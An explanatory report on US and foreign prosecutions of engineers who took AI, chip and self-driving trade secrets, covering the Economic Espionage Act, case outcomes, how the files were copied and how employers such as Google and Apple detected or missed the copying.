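# How insiders took AI, chip and self-driving secrets, and how their prosecutions ended

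## The law and the cases compared

Insider trade secret theft occurs when employees or contractors take confidential business information that they have authorised access to. In the technology industry, the insider is usually an engineer who takes files such as chip designs, source code, circuit drawings or internal documents. Often the engineer is about to leave for a competitor or a start-up, sometimes abroad. Since 2018, US prosecutors have brought cases against former engineers at Google, Apple, Broadcom and several smaller firms, and prosecutors in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands have brought cases over chip technology. The American cases rest mainly on the Economic Espionage Act of 1996.

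### What counts as a trade secret

A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. The owner does not register it, and the protection lasts as long as the secrecy does. A patent, by contrast, requires the inventor to publish the invention and grants a monopoly on it for a fixed number of years.

The federal definition of a trade secret covers almost any technical or business information, on paper or stored electronically, according to the Congressional Research Service overview *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024). The "reasonable measures" a company must take to protect the information ordinarily mean limiting who has access and telling employees that it is confidential. A company can share the information with staff who need it for their work without losing protection,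 so an engineer with a valid login can still steal it.

"Not generally known" is the harder phrase, because its meaning depends on whose knowledge counts. Until 2016 the statute referred to the public, which knows almost nothing about the inside of a network chip. Congress then replaced "the public" with another person who could get economic value from the information. On that wording, a design that every competing chip designer knows is not a secret, even if nobody else knows it. Huawei's lawyer gave a Brooklyn jury a short version of this argument, "You can't steal a secret that isn't a secret," quoted in *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets* (Sisak and Neumeister, 2026).

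### Why copying became a federal crime

Before 1996, a company that lost a trade secret mostly had to sue under state law. Federal prosecutors had to use statutes written for other purposes, such as wire fraud or the National Stolen Property Act of 1934, which concerned moving stolen goods across state lines. In 1991, a federal appeals court ruled in *United States v. Brown* that a computer program's source code did not count as "goods" under the 1934 Act. On that reading, the Act did not cover someone who copied a program and left the original in place.

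Congress was also worried about foreign spying. The FBI's director, Louis Freeh, told legislators that with the Cold War over, foreign governments were turning their intelligence services on American companies. The Economic Espionage Act dealt with both problems, so it contains two offences. Section 1832, trade secret theft, covers ordinary commercial stealing, and section 1831, economic espionage, covers stealing that benefits a foreign government.

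As worded in 1996, section 1832 covered only secrets connected with a product headed for the market. Sergey Aleynikov, a Goldman Sachs programmer who copied code from the bank's high-speed trading system, won his appeal in 2012 because Goldman never meant to sell the system. Congress amended the section the same year. It now also covers secrets behind products and services that a company uses, or intends to use, in business across state or national borders, according to the Congressional Research Service. The change matters a good deal to AI companies because their most valuable engineering often runs inside their own data centres and is never sold.

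### The two offences

To convict someone of trade secret theft, prosecutors must prove five things:

1. The information was a trade secret.
2. It related to a product or service used in, or intended for, interstate or foreign commerce.
3. The defendant knowingly took, copied, sent or received it without authorisation.
4. The defendant meant to turn it to the economic benefit of someone other than the owner (the defendant counts as someone else).
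5. The defendant intended or knew that the owner would be injured.

Points 3 to 5 concern the defendant's state of mind, so prosecutors need not show that anybody made money from the files or that the owner lost any. It is enough that the defendant was practically certain of causing the owner some disadvantage. Lawyers still disagree about point 3. Some read it as requiring that the defendant knew the material was a trade secret, while the Justice Department holds that the defendant need not have understood the legal definition. The department argues that companies do not always tell their own staff about every measure that protects a secret, so few employees could know that the definition was met.

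Economic espionage has fewer elements than theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors must still prove a trade secret and a knowing, unauthorised taking, but they don't have to prove a link to commerce, economic benefit or injury to the owner. They must instead prove that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls.

Trade secret theft carries up to 10 years in prison per count, and economic espionage up to 15. An individual can be fined up to $250,000 for theft and $5 million for espionage, or twice the gain or loss if that is more. A company can be fined up to $5 million or three times the value of the secret for theft, and up to $10 million or three times the value for espionage. Attempt and conspiracy carry the same maximum penalties as the completed crime, so an engineer whom agents stop at the airport can be punished as severely as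 one who delivers the files.

The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, shows most clearly how the two offences differ in practice. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* announced in January 2026 that a San Francisco jury had convicted Ding on seven counts each of economic espionage and trade secret theft, covering seven categories of secrets about Google's AI supercomputers. In August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned all seven espionage convictions. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), Chhabria found enough evidence of theft but too little that Ding intended or knew that the Chinese government would benefit. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* describes that intent or knowledge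 as the only difference between the two sets of charges. This is nearly right. Theft also has extra elements of its own, but they were not the reason the judge overturned only the espionage convictions.

The ruling cut Ding's maximum possible sentence from 175 years to 70. He was sentenced on 1 September 2026 to one year minus a day, as Miller (2026) reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Statutory maximums are a poor guide to what defendants in these cases serve, because judges start from the Sentencing Guidelines, advisory rules for calculating a recommended range from the facts of the crime, above all the money lost.

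### From copying to sentence

These cases usually proceed from copying to discovery, referral, search, charge, plea or trial, and sentence. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* describes the early stages in unusual detail, though its account is still allegation. Prosecutors say that Samaneh Ghandali, then at Google, sent hundreds of files, including trade secrets, to a third-party messaging platform. Google's security systems detected this, and the company revoked her access in August 2023. She then allegedly signed an affidavit denying that she had shared anything confidential outside Google. A grand jury indicted her, her sister Soroor Ghandali and her husband, Mohammadjavad Khosravi, on 18 February 2026, two and a half years after the discovery. The indictment also accuses the three of moving confidential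 documents to Iran and destroying evidence. The obstruction count carries up to 20 years in prison, twice the maximum for the theft.

A company that discovers a suspected theft can make a criminal referral by reporting it to prosecutors or the FBI. It can also sue, or do neither. Occasionally a judge makes the referral instead. Anthony Levandowski, who had helped lead Google's self-driving car project before joining Uber, was criminally charged after Judge William Alsup recommended an investigation. Alsup was hearing the civil suit that Waymo, Google's self-driving company, had brought against Uber. Arkansas Online called his recommendation unusual.

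If the FBI takes the case, agents look for the files themselves. BNN Bloomberg (2022) reported that an FBI affidavit in the case of Jizhong Chen, an Apple engineer, described a hard drive with thousands of sensitive documents and about 100 photographs from inside Apple's self-driving facility. Agents arrested Chen before he could board a flight to China. He had told Apple he was going to visit his ill father.

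Prosecutors can add charges after an arrest. Ding's first indictment, in March 2024, contained four counts of theft and none of espionage, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. The fourteen counts that went to the jury came from a replacement indictment eleven months later.

Most defendants whose cases have been resolved pleaded guilty, usually to much less than the original charge. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail* records that Levandowski admitted one count out of 33 and received 18 months. Even after a guilty verdict at trial, the judge can enter a judgment of acquittal, a ruling that the evidence could not support conviction. Chhabria did so on the espionage counts.

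The time from charge to sentence varies widely. Levandowski's case took about a year. The case of Xiaolang Zhang, another Apple engineer, took more than five and a half. A grand jury indicted him in July 2018, he pleaded guilty in August 2022, and the judge sentenced him in February 2024, when the self-driving hardware he had copied was several years old.

### The cases

The table puts the main US cases in order of the year of charge, with the latest known position of each in December 2026.

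| Defendant | Whose secrets | Technology | Charged | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang Chen and three other former employees | Applied Materials | Equipment for making LED and other chips | 2017 | Indictment only |
| Xiaolang Zhang | Apple | Circuit board for a self-driving car | 2018 | Guilty plea to one count; 120 days in prison |
| UMC and Fujian Jinhua | Micron | Memory chips | 2018 | UMC: guilty plea, $60 million fine. Fujian Jinhua: acquittal in 2024 |
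| Jizhong Chen | Apple | Self-driving car project | 2019 | Not-guilty plea; still pending in February 2024 |
| Anthony Levandowski | Google's self-driving unit | Self-driving cars | 2019 | Guilty plea to one count; 18 months; presidential pardon in January 2021 |
| Huawei | Cisco, Motorola, T-Mobile and others | Routers, other telecoms equipment, a robotic arm | 2019 | Guilty on 10 of 12 counts in November 2026; appeal planned |
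| Peter Kim | Broadcom | Networking chips | 2021 | Guilty plea; eight months in prison |
| Weibao Wang | Apple | Self-driving car software | 2023 | In China when prosecutors announced the charges |
| Linwei Ding | Google | AI chips and supercomputer software | 2024 | Seven theft convictions; one year minus a day; appeal pending |
| Guy Galanti | Green Technology Investments | Chip-testing design | 2025 | Guilty plea; time served |
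| Samaneh Ghandali, Soroor Ghandali, Mohammadjavad Khosravi | Google and other companies | Processor security and cryptography | 2026 | On bond in March 2026; Khosravi's plea is not guilty |

The cases differ in how much has been proved or admitted. Ding and Huawei lost jury trials. Zhang, Levandowski, Kim, Galanti and UMC pleaded guilty, but a plea covers only the counts in it, so Levandowski's other 32 counts remain untested allegations. Jizhong Chen, Wang, the Ghandali sisters and Khosravi have only been accused. The Applied Materials entry covers the indictment but not the outcome of the case.

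Zhang's single count shows how small the proven part of a case can be. Prosecutors had accused him of downloading a 25-page document with circuit-board drawings to his wife's computer while he prepared to join a Chinese electric-car start-up, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Apple Engineer Sentenced to 4 Months for Trade Secrets Theft* (2024). NTD's *Chinese-Born Ex-Apple Engineer Sentenced to 4 Months for Stealing Trade Secrets* noted that Jizhong Chen's case, which began six months after Zhang's, was still open when Zhang was sentenced.

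The Micron case involved companies as well as individuals. Prosecutors alleged that engineers leaving Micron's Taiwanese operation took memory-chip designs to UMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer that was developing similar chips with Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese state-backed firm. UMC pleaded guilty in 2020. A judge acquitted Fujian Jinhua after a trial without a jury.

The Huawei case differs from the others because only a company was on trial, in Brooklyn, and most of the episodes prosecutors described were not thefts by a victim's own staff. A person working for Huawei allegedly photographed the circuits of a rival's device at a Chicago trade show, and a Huawei worker allegedly removed a robotic arm from a competitor's laboratory. The jury convicted the company of conspiracy to steal trade secrets, bank fraud and other charges, but acquitted it of racketeering conspiracy, the most serious count.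 Sisak and Neumeister give the sentencing date as September 2027. Huawei also has a second American criminal case, according to Bishop (2026), in *Huawei's Long-Awaited NY RICO Trial Moved To Fall*.

Galanti's case is the least famous here and the fastest of the recent ones. He was a senior manager at a small Arizona firm that services semiconductor-testing machines, and he admitted conspiring to steal the firm's new design for finding defects in glass wafers. His co-conspirator ran a competing company in Taiwan. Galanti was sentenced to time served in June 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case* reports that he had been in custody since September 2025, so he served a little over nine months, not far short of Ding's term.

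Two of the newest cases are still open. Courthouse News reported that Khosravi pleaded not guilty in March 2026, when he and the Ghandali sisters were out on bond. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The State Department has also imposed sanctions on his business network, five Chinese entities according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026).

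### What the sample leaves out

The table includes only cases that were discovered and made public. It omits engineers whose copying left no trace and those whose employers noticed but settled quietly. Nobody knows how many people got away, so the table cannot show how common insider theft is or how often employers catch it. It probably also makes insiders who steal look more careless than they are.

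Prosecutors' choices also shape the sample. From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department's China Initiative gave priority to cases linked to China, so the number of defendants with Chinese connections partly reflects where investigators were looking. Nine of the eleven rows come from a single federal district, Northern California. One US attorney's office and a small group of judges handle Silicon Valley's cases there, and their habits could easily be mistaken for features of the law.

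No row in the table concerns model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. According to the International AI Safety Report 2026, there were no known confirmed thefts of weights as of December 2025. The insiders in these cases took, or allegedly took, designs, code and documents. Engineers read such files every day for work, but a leading model's weights can run to hundreds of gigabytes and few employees need a copy. How easily Zhang or Ding copied documents is therefore weak evidence of how easily an insider could copy a model.

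## How the files left the company

Each engineer in these cases had a working login and did not break into the employer's computers. The engineers copied files to places their employers did not control, which security staff call exfiltration. They used ordinary tools such as personal cloud storage, a note-taking program, portable drives and a camera.

### Ding and the notes program

The fullest evidence concerns Linwei Ding, because his case went to trial. Ding joined Google in May 2019 and worked on software that lets thousands of AI chips run as one machine. According to The Wire China's account of the trial, he took notes from his first day, using Apple's standard Notes app on his Google-issued MacBook. Some notes were personal, such as a summary of a self-help book, but others held text and screenshots from Moma, Google's confidential intranet.

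On 21 May 2022 Ding converted 129 notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal Google account. Further rounds in June and July brought the total to nearly 600 documents. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) dates his last upload in this series to 2 May 2023. Prosecutors argued that the uploads kept pace with Ding's plans for a start-up in China. They told the jury that he uploaded more Google documents when potential investors wanted more technical detail, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

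Google's data-loss prevention software, which monitors and logs transfers of company files, relied partly on signs of where a document came from. Matt Linton, a member of Google's security team, testified that Ding's copying and pasting through Notes removed those signs, including author identifiers and the name of the internal folder. *Google Engineer Cut-And-Pasted To Evade Security, Jury Told* (Eslinger, 2026) reported a security manager's testimony that Ding had evaded Google's systems in this way.

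"Evaded" could mean that Ding intended to get around the software or only that he did. He had kept notes on his work for three years before the first upload, so the habit probably didn't start as a way around the software. His lawyers told the jury that the notes were personal and meant to help him remember his work at Google, but the jury convicted him. In June 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft verdicts, writing that Ding had "surreptitiously uploaded" the secrets. Chhabria found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and his start-up, Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

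The software didn't flag these uploads, but Google's logs recorded them. Investigators found them in Ding's network history at the end of December 2023, almost eight months after the last upload. His personal account still held more than 1,000 of the files when the FBI searched it in January 2024. Ding had tried to clean up his work laptop by deleting thousands of exported PDFs and emptying the trash, but the laptop's logs recorded the deletions.

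He also moved material on three later occasions in 2023. In August he uploaded a video from his work computer to his personal account and made it visible to anyone with the link. An executive of MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up incubator, opened it three days later, according to logs. Prosecutors said the video showed Ding explaining technology Google had built. They offered no evidence that he had sent the documents themselves to anyone or opened the notes again after uploading them.

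In early December Ding sent 66 files to a second personal account, and this time Google noticed. Later that month he downloaded the older PDFs from the first account to his own laptop. Prosecutors called the uploads and the download two instances of the same crime. Chhabria doubted this because Ding already had the files, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*. On that view, the theft was complete once the files reached the personal account.

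### How much Ding took

Published figures for Ding's copying run from 105 to 14,000. They fit together once it is clear what each one counts.

The first indictment, announced by the U.S. Department of Justice in March 2024, alleged that Ding had uploaded more than 500 unique files. Eleven months later, the replacement indictment raised the number to more than 1,000. Both indictments give the same dates for the uploads, so the number probably rose because investigators had examined more of the material. By the trial, the government had an exact total of 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages. All three figures cover everything taken, including material that nobody claimed was a trade secret.

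The other two figures cover only the alleged secrets. Prosecutors picked out 105 of the 1,255 documents and sorted them into the seven categories in the charges. When the U.S. Department of Justice announced the verdict, it cited "more than two thousand pages" containing trade secrets. The Wire China reports that the government said 2,425 pages contained secrets, and these are very probably the pages of the 105 documents. If so, the alleged secrets made up about one in twelve documents and one in six pages.

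Some reports confuse pages with files. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reports that Ding transferred over 14,000 files, but the correct unit is pages. The error is easy to miss because 14,000 files is the correct figure for Anthony Levandowski, another former Google engineer.

Ding's main uploads ran from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, but the theft counts cover only 1 June 2022 to 17 April 2023, so they exclude the 129 files he uploaded on the first day. Of the 105 documents from the charged period, he had uploaded 55 by the end of summer 2022, before he had a company of his own. Jurors had to mark on the verdict form which documents they believed were trade secrets that Ding had stolen.

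### Personal accounts and personal laptops

Guangzhi Cao worked on the neural network behind Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and left in January 2019 for the Chinese carmaker Xpeng. Tesla's *Complaint* (2019), which opened a civil suit against him, alleges that he backed up whole collections of source code, more than 300,000 files and directories by Tesla's count, to his personal iCloud account between 25 March and 26 December 2018. It also alleges that he compressed all the Autopilot code in November, while he was looking for another job.

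Cao admitted uploading Tesla's files but denied stealing trade secrets, according to Engadget (2019). Even Tesla's complaint describes the uploads as "backup copies", and many people use iCloud for backups. The deletions can also be read in two ways. Tesla says that in his last weeks Cao deleted more than 120,000 files from his work computer, disconnected his iCloud account and cleared his browser history, all without telling anyone. His lawyers told the court that he had made "extensive efforts" to delete or remove Tesla's files before he left, Business Insider reported. Both sides may be describing some of the same deletions.

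According to TechNode (2020), Tesla later claimed that Cao had also copied the Autopilot source code onto a SanDisk thumb drive. This remains only Tesla's claim, and Cao's admission about iCloud does not cover it.

On 11 December 2015 Levandowski downloaded about 14,000 files from SVN, a password-protected server where Google's self-driving team kept its hardware designs, and three days later he transferred them from his Google laptop to his personal one. Between October 2015 and January 2016 he also downloaded at least 20 files from the team's Google Drive directly to his personal laptop. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2019) lists a name, date and source for each of the 33 files behind the charges, so some record of the downloads must have survived, but it does not identify the log or device that held that record.

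Levandowski's conviction rests on a single file, which was not among the 14,000 that made the case famous. Of the 33 files in the charges, 26 came from SVN and mostly contained circuit designs for laser sensors, and seven came from Google Drive. He pleaded guilty over one of the Drive files, a tracking document called "Chauffeur TL weekly updates – Q4 2015". The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Uber Self-Driving Car Executive Signs Agreement To Plead Guilty* records that he admitted downloading the SVN files too, but admitted an intent to profit only from the Drive files. He also admitted opening the tracking document after he had resigned. According to KQED, when prosecutors announced the charges, his lawyer said that he had downloaded the files as an authorised employee and never took them to Uber or any other company. Nearly everyone in these cases downloaded files as an authorised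 employee.

Engineers in chip and sensor work have faced similar accusations. Some of the documents Ding took described Google's AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit, including its instruction sets and internal specifications. Samaneh Ghandali allegedly transferred files through a messaging platform, and Google's systems detected the transfers. She has not been convicted. Chenguang Gong, an engineer at a research company near Los Angeles, transferred more than 3,600 files from his employer and pleaded guilty to one count of trade secret theft, the U.S. Department of Justice announced. The stolen technology was designed to detect missile launches and track missiles in flight.

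### AirDrop and the hardware laboratory

Xiaolang Zhang designed and tested circuit boards for Apple's self-driving car project. On the weekend of 28 and 29 April 2018, while on paternity leave, he searched Apple's confidential databases and downloaded large amounts of material. According to *Criminal Complaint* (2018), by the FBI agent Eric Proudfoot, one database logged 3,390 rows of activity by Zhang on those two days, compared with 1,484 from July 2017 to March 2018.

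Zhang then sent the data to his wife's laptop by AirDrop, which transfers files wirelessly between nearby Apple devices. Apple's database logs recorded the searches and downloads, but the evidence of the transfer that Proudfoot cites came from the wife's laptop. Its event log recorded AirDrop activity on 29 and 30 April, and one of its folders held about 40 gigabytes of data. Zhang admitted the transfer to Apple, saying he wanted to study the data on his own. He later admitted it to the FBI, explaining that he would have to hand in his work laptop when he resigned and wanted to keep access to the files.

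*Engineer admits stealing Apple Car trade secrets* (Hearing, 2022) gives the amount as 24 gigabytes. This is probably 60 per cent of the 40 gigabytes, since Apple's investigators had classed about that share of the data on the laptop as "highly problematic". Prosecutors brought charges over only the 25-page document of circuit-board drawings.

Zhang is also the only engineer here known to have carried out equipment. He took two circuit boards and a Linux server from Apple's hardware laboratory and returned them when Apple questioned him. Proudfoot, the more careful source, writes that cameras showed Zhang leaving on the evening of 28 April with a keyboard, some cables and a large box, but does not say what was in the box. Hearing writes that the cameras caught him stealing the boards and the server. Zhang said he had taken them earlier, before his leave began, because he thought they would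 be useful in a new job he was seeking inside Apple.

### Drives and photographs

The criminal complaint against Jizhong Chen, who worked on the same Apple project, alleges that he backed up his entire work computer to his own hard drive. Digital Guardian's *Second Engineer Accused of Stealing Autonomous Car Trade Secrets from Apple* quotes the complaint, which mentions over 2,000 confidential files, including manuals and schematics. Prosecutors say Chen admitted the backup, according to the South China Morning Post. Digital Trends reported that he called it an "insurance policy" when investigators asked. Chen has pleaded not guilty, and no jury has considered either statement.

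A colleague saw Chen taking pictures with a wide-angle lens inside the project's secure workspace on 11 January 2019, and Apple later found about 100 photographs from the building on his personal devices. Two of them led to charges, one showing a wiring harness for a self-driving car and the other showing how the car's sensors work together. Ding's 14,000 pages also included 4,374 screenshots, but he uploaded them from a Google laptop, so the company had a record of the transfer.

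The public record does not show how Apple's files reached Weibao Wang's home. Wang was a software engineer on Apple's self-driving project until April 2018. When agents searched his home that June, they found Apple material on his desktop computer and an external hard drive, including the project's entire source code. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2023) does not explain how he moved it. Apple's access logs showed only that he had opened large amounts of sensitive material in his last days at the company.

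The dates of the charges are also puzzling. The indictment dates the theft of the entire source code to about 11 August 2016, five months after Wang joined Apple, but describes the copy on his devices as the version from around the time he left, twenty months later. He may have taken one copy early and replaced it with a later one, but the indictment doesn't say so. The other five counts date from April 2018, one of them from about 18 April, two days after his last day. Metadata indicated that he had last opened most of the charged files after leaving, while working for the American subsidiary of a Chinese self-driving company. Wang has not been tried, so these remain allegations.

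### Access, tools and skill

Tighter access lists would have reduced the number of people able to copy the files, but they probably would not have stopped these engineers. Tesla allowed only about 40 people to see its neural network code, and Cao was one of them. Apple had cleared about 5,000 of its 135,000 employees to know about the car project, and roughly 2,700 of those could open at least one of the databases. The indictment says that Google restricted Ding's documents to employees whose work required them. His lawyers said that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Either way, Ding was entitled to read what he copied.

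Ding, Zhang, Levandowski and Cao were expert engineers, but copying the files took so little skill that an office worker with no technical training could have done it. The court papers on the four men describe no stolen passwords or malicious software. The most sophisticated method they describe is Ding's copying and pasting into Notes.

Because the tools were ordinary, almost every engineer could offer an innocent explanation. Ding told a Google investigator that he had uploaded the December files as evidence of his work. Zhang said he wanted to study, and Chen said he wanted insurance. None of these explanations is absurd, since people do back up their computers and keep records of their own work. But they didn't make it permissible to keep a copy, because Google, Apple and Tesla all had rules or agreements against it. The explanations matter more to the criminal charge, which depends on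 what the engineer intended.

The amount of data taken is a poor guide to how serious a case is. Levandowski downloaded about 14,000 files from the server and at least 20 from Google Drive, but prosecutors charged him over only 33 files, and his guilty plea covered one. Zhang took 40 gigabytes and faced a single charge over 25 pages. Cao's total, the largest here, includes directories as well as files, and a collection of source code can contain thousands of very small files. The volumes in the table are therefore not comparable.

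| Engineer | Route | Volume | Time span | Trace, and where it was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding (convicted of theft) | Notes program, then PDFs, then a personal Google account | 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages | 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023 | Logs of Google's network and his work laptop; files in his personal account |
| Guangzhi Cao (admitted uploading, denied theft) | Personal iCloud account | Over 300,000 files and directories, by Tesla's count | 25 March to 26 December 2018 | Forensic traces, apparently on his Tesla computer |
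| Anthony Levandowski (admitted the copying; guilty plea to one count) | Work laptop to personal laptop; Google Drive to personal laptop | About 14,000 files, then at least 20 more | October 2015 to January 2016 | Dated downloads; location of the record not stated in the indictment |
| Xiaolang Zhang (admitted the copying; guilty plea) | AirDrop to his wife's laptop; hardware carried out | Folder of about 40 gigabytes; two circuit boards and a server | 28 to 30 April 2018 for the files | Apple's database logs; event log on his wife's laptop |
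| Jizhong Chen (accused) | Backup to a personal hard drive; photographs | Over 2,000 files; about 100 photographs | Colleague's sighting on 11 January 2019 | His own drive and devices |
| Weibao Wang (accused) | Not stated in the indictment | Entire project source code and other files | August 2016 and April 2018 | Apple's access logs; his desktop computer and external drive |
| Samaneh Ghandali (accused) | Messaging platform | Hundreds of files | Before Google cut off her access in August 2023 | Google's security systems |

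## What gave the copying away

Google's logs recorded Linwei Ding's first uploads on 21 May 2022. Google found the uploads on 29 December 2023, 587 days later, after someone outside the company had mentioned his start-up. Most of the other employers also had some record of the copying before they knew about it, but had no reason to look.

### Alerts and records

A large company collects far more information about its staff than anyone can read. Google security officials testified at Ding's trial about a system called Santa, which monitors company computers. It captures about three trillion data points a day, The Wire China reported, and the software that tracks uploads and downloads records six million events a day. Most of this stays in audit logs, the stored records of who opened, copied or moved which file and when. An investigator who has a name can easily search these logs, but to catch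 someone nobody suspects, software has to pick out the event and alert a person.

Data-loss prevention software uses rules to detect copying. A rule can be based on where a file is going, such as a personal Dropbox account, and on labels that show where it came from. Ding's pasted notes had lost those labels.

Google also authenticated every device before it could join the company network and required employees to confirm their logins with a second step, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's indictment of Ding. These checks are meant to keep strangers out, so an insider passes them easily. They are still useful after a theft because they tie each log entry to one machine and one account.

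Badge readers record whose badge opened a door, and cameras at most of Google's entrances film who was carrying it. Google put badge times, login IP addresses and second-step confirmations into one database, which software and analysts checked regularly. One check produces what Google calls an "Impossible Location Signal". The system notifies the security team if an employee's account connects through an IP address registered in one place while their badge opens a door somewhere else. The mismatch could mean a stolen password or a borrowed badge, but it could also be harmless, since an IP address isn't always registered where the user is.

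### How Google found Ding

Google's attention was caught by 66 files that Ding uploaded on 2 December 2023, while he was in China looking for investors. Some of the files contained information about Google employees, so security staff worried that he planned to leave and take colleagues with him, according to The Wire China.

Bradley Fuller, a senior investigator, questioned Ding by video on 8 December at nine in the morning in California, which was one in the morning in China. Fuller testified that Ding looked slightly dishevelled, was in a very dark room and did not seem to be in the office. Ding said he had no other job and wasn't looking for one.

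Ding then signed what Google calls a self-deletion affidavit, in which he said he had searched his devices and accounts for non-public Google information and had "permanently deleted and/or destroyed all copies". Fuller closed the case, but Ding still had the earlier uploads in his first personal account.

A deletion statement is reasonable for employees who copied files carelessly, because most of them will delete the files, but it is useless against someone willing to lie. Fuller could have checked what Ding said against Ding's network history, which already contained a year of uploads. Google searched that history three weeks later and found them.

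On 14 December, without Google's knowledge, Ding booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January. He resigned on 26 December. Two days later, Google's logs recorded him trying to open a series of internal documents, including some he had no permission to see, but no internal alarm went off.

That night an outside informant, whose identity is not public, told Google that Ding had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing on 24 November as the chief executive of his own start-up. Google suspended Ding's network access about an hour later. In the morning he came in on a guest badge, tried repeatedly to log in, and spent part of the next hour deleting files before Google locked his laptop remotely.

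Investigators searched Ding's network history only then, and found the uploads of May 2022 to May 2023. The indictment dates the search to about 29 December, when the first upload was 587 days old and the last was 241. A search on 8 December would have found them only 21 days sooner, but those days mattered because Ding was ten days from his flight when the tip arrived.

### The borrowed badge

Google's investigators also checked footage from the entrance to Ding's building and saw another employee scanning Ding's badge on 4, 6 and 8 December, when he was in China. The employee, his intern (Bloomberg Government says former intern), said he had asked her to do it so that he would appear to be at work. She told the court she had not known he was raising money for a start-up. She also said employees quite often swiped badges for one another after Google tightened its office attendance rules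 in 2023.

The scans hid Ding's absence from anyone who looked only at the badge records, but they should also have made him easier to catch. His laptop was in China on the same days his badge was in California, a mismatch that the Impossible Location Signal was designed to find. The Wire China reports that Google failed to flag it. One guess is that employees often swiped in for colleagues, which made such mismatches common and mostly innocent, and that analysts learned to ignore them.

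One of the scans was on 8 December, the day of Fuller's video call. That day's badge record would have contradicted Fuller's impression that Ding was not in the office, but the camera footage would have confirmed it.

As another safeguard, Google automatically limited the network access of employees who travelled to China, according to the indictment. Whatever those limits were, they did not prevent the upload of 2 December. Ding had already spent nearly five months in China, from October 2022 to March 2023, while employed at Google.

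Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who tracks Chinese espionage cases, called Google's handling of the insider threat "horrific". That seems harsh for the first uploads, given six million transfers a day and a method that removed the labels. The criticism is fairer for December 2023, when an investigator had Ding's name, a suspicious transfer and a year of relevant logs.

### How other employers found out

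Apple discovered Xiaolang Zhang's copying much faster, mainly because he resigned right afterwards. On Monday 30 April 2018, after a weekend of downloading, he told his supervisor that he was going back to China to be near his ill mother, and also mentioned a job at Xpeng. The supervisor thought him "evasive" and brought in a security team, which took his company devices and walked him off the campus, SecurityWeek reported. Apple ended his network access at once and began a forensic analysis, according to the US Department of Justice.

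Zhang's activity in one database that weekend was about 300 times his usual daily rate. A simple rule that counted downloads could have flagged him on the Saturday, but the published accounts of the discovery begin with the supervisor.

Apple had also checked its cameras by the time it called Zhang back for an interview. He denied taking any hardware but later admitted it, according to Courthouse News. Apple then gave the FBI its file listings, camera images and badge history. Fuller's interview with Ding went differently because Fuller knew about only 66 files.

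Weibao Wang left Apple on 16 April 2018, two weeks before Zhang resigned. Apple's evidence against him came from access logs for his last days at the company. If the indictment is right that he first took the project's source code around 11 August 2016, he had it for 613 days before he left, longer than Google took to discover Ding's uploads. Agents searched Wang's and Zhang's homes in June 2018. Zhang's resignation may have prompted Apple to look again at other employees who had recently left, but nothing in Wang's indictment confirms this.

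Apple began investigating Jizhong Chen only after a colleague reported him for taking photographs, according to CNN (2019), which drew on the criminal complaint. Investigators said he had photographed his work screen, which bypassed Apple's network monitoring. Photographing a screen doesn't move any files, so the monitoring software has nothing to record.

Business Insider attributed the colleague's report to Apple's secrecy training. Only about 1,200 people had access to the building, and they knew how strict the rules were. Chen said the pictures were for job applications within Apple, while Apple says he was applying to a Chinese rival, according to the South China Morning Post. He had been at Apple for about six months, so any copying went undetected for at most that long.

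Waymo learned about Anthony Levandowski's downloads partly by luck. In its 2017 lawsuit against Uber, Waymo said it was already uneasy about the way he and several colleagues had left. Then, in December 2016, a supplier mistakenly copied Waymo into an email with drawings of an Uber circuit board that closely resembled Waymo's own. Levandowski had taken the 14,000 files a year earlier.

The case of Samaneh Ghandali, which involves processor security, is the best example of an alert that worked. According to prosecutors, whose charges against her are unproven, Google's own systems detected her transfers and the company then cut off her access. Like Ding, she signed a statement that prosecutors call false. Google accepted Ding's affidavit less than four months after revoking Ghandali's access, although it may not yet have known that anything was wrong with her statement.

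### Whether monitoring caught them

Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say* (2024) quotes a Google spokesperson as saying after Ding's arrest, "After an investigation, we found that this employee stole numerous documents". The statement is accurate but omits what started the investigation. The indictment gives the same account under a heading about how Google detected the exfiltration. A reader could easily conclude that Google's monitoring uncovered the main theft.

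The table sorts the discoveries by what first drew the employer's attention. Ding appears twice because Google discovered his two sets of uploads in different ways.

| Engineer | First known or alleged copying | Discovery | Delay | First trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, main uploads | 21 May 2022 | 29 December 2023 | 587 days | Tip from outside |
| Linwei Ding, 66 files | 2 December 2023 | By 8 December 2023 | Six days at most | Live alert |
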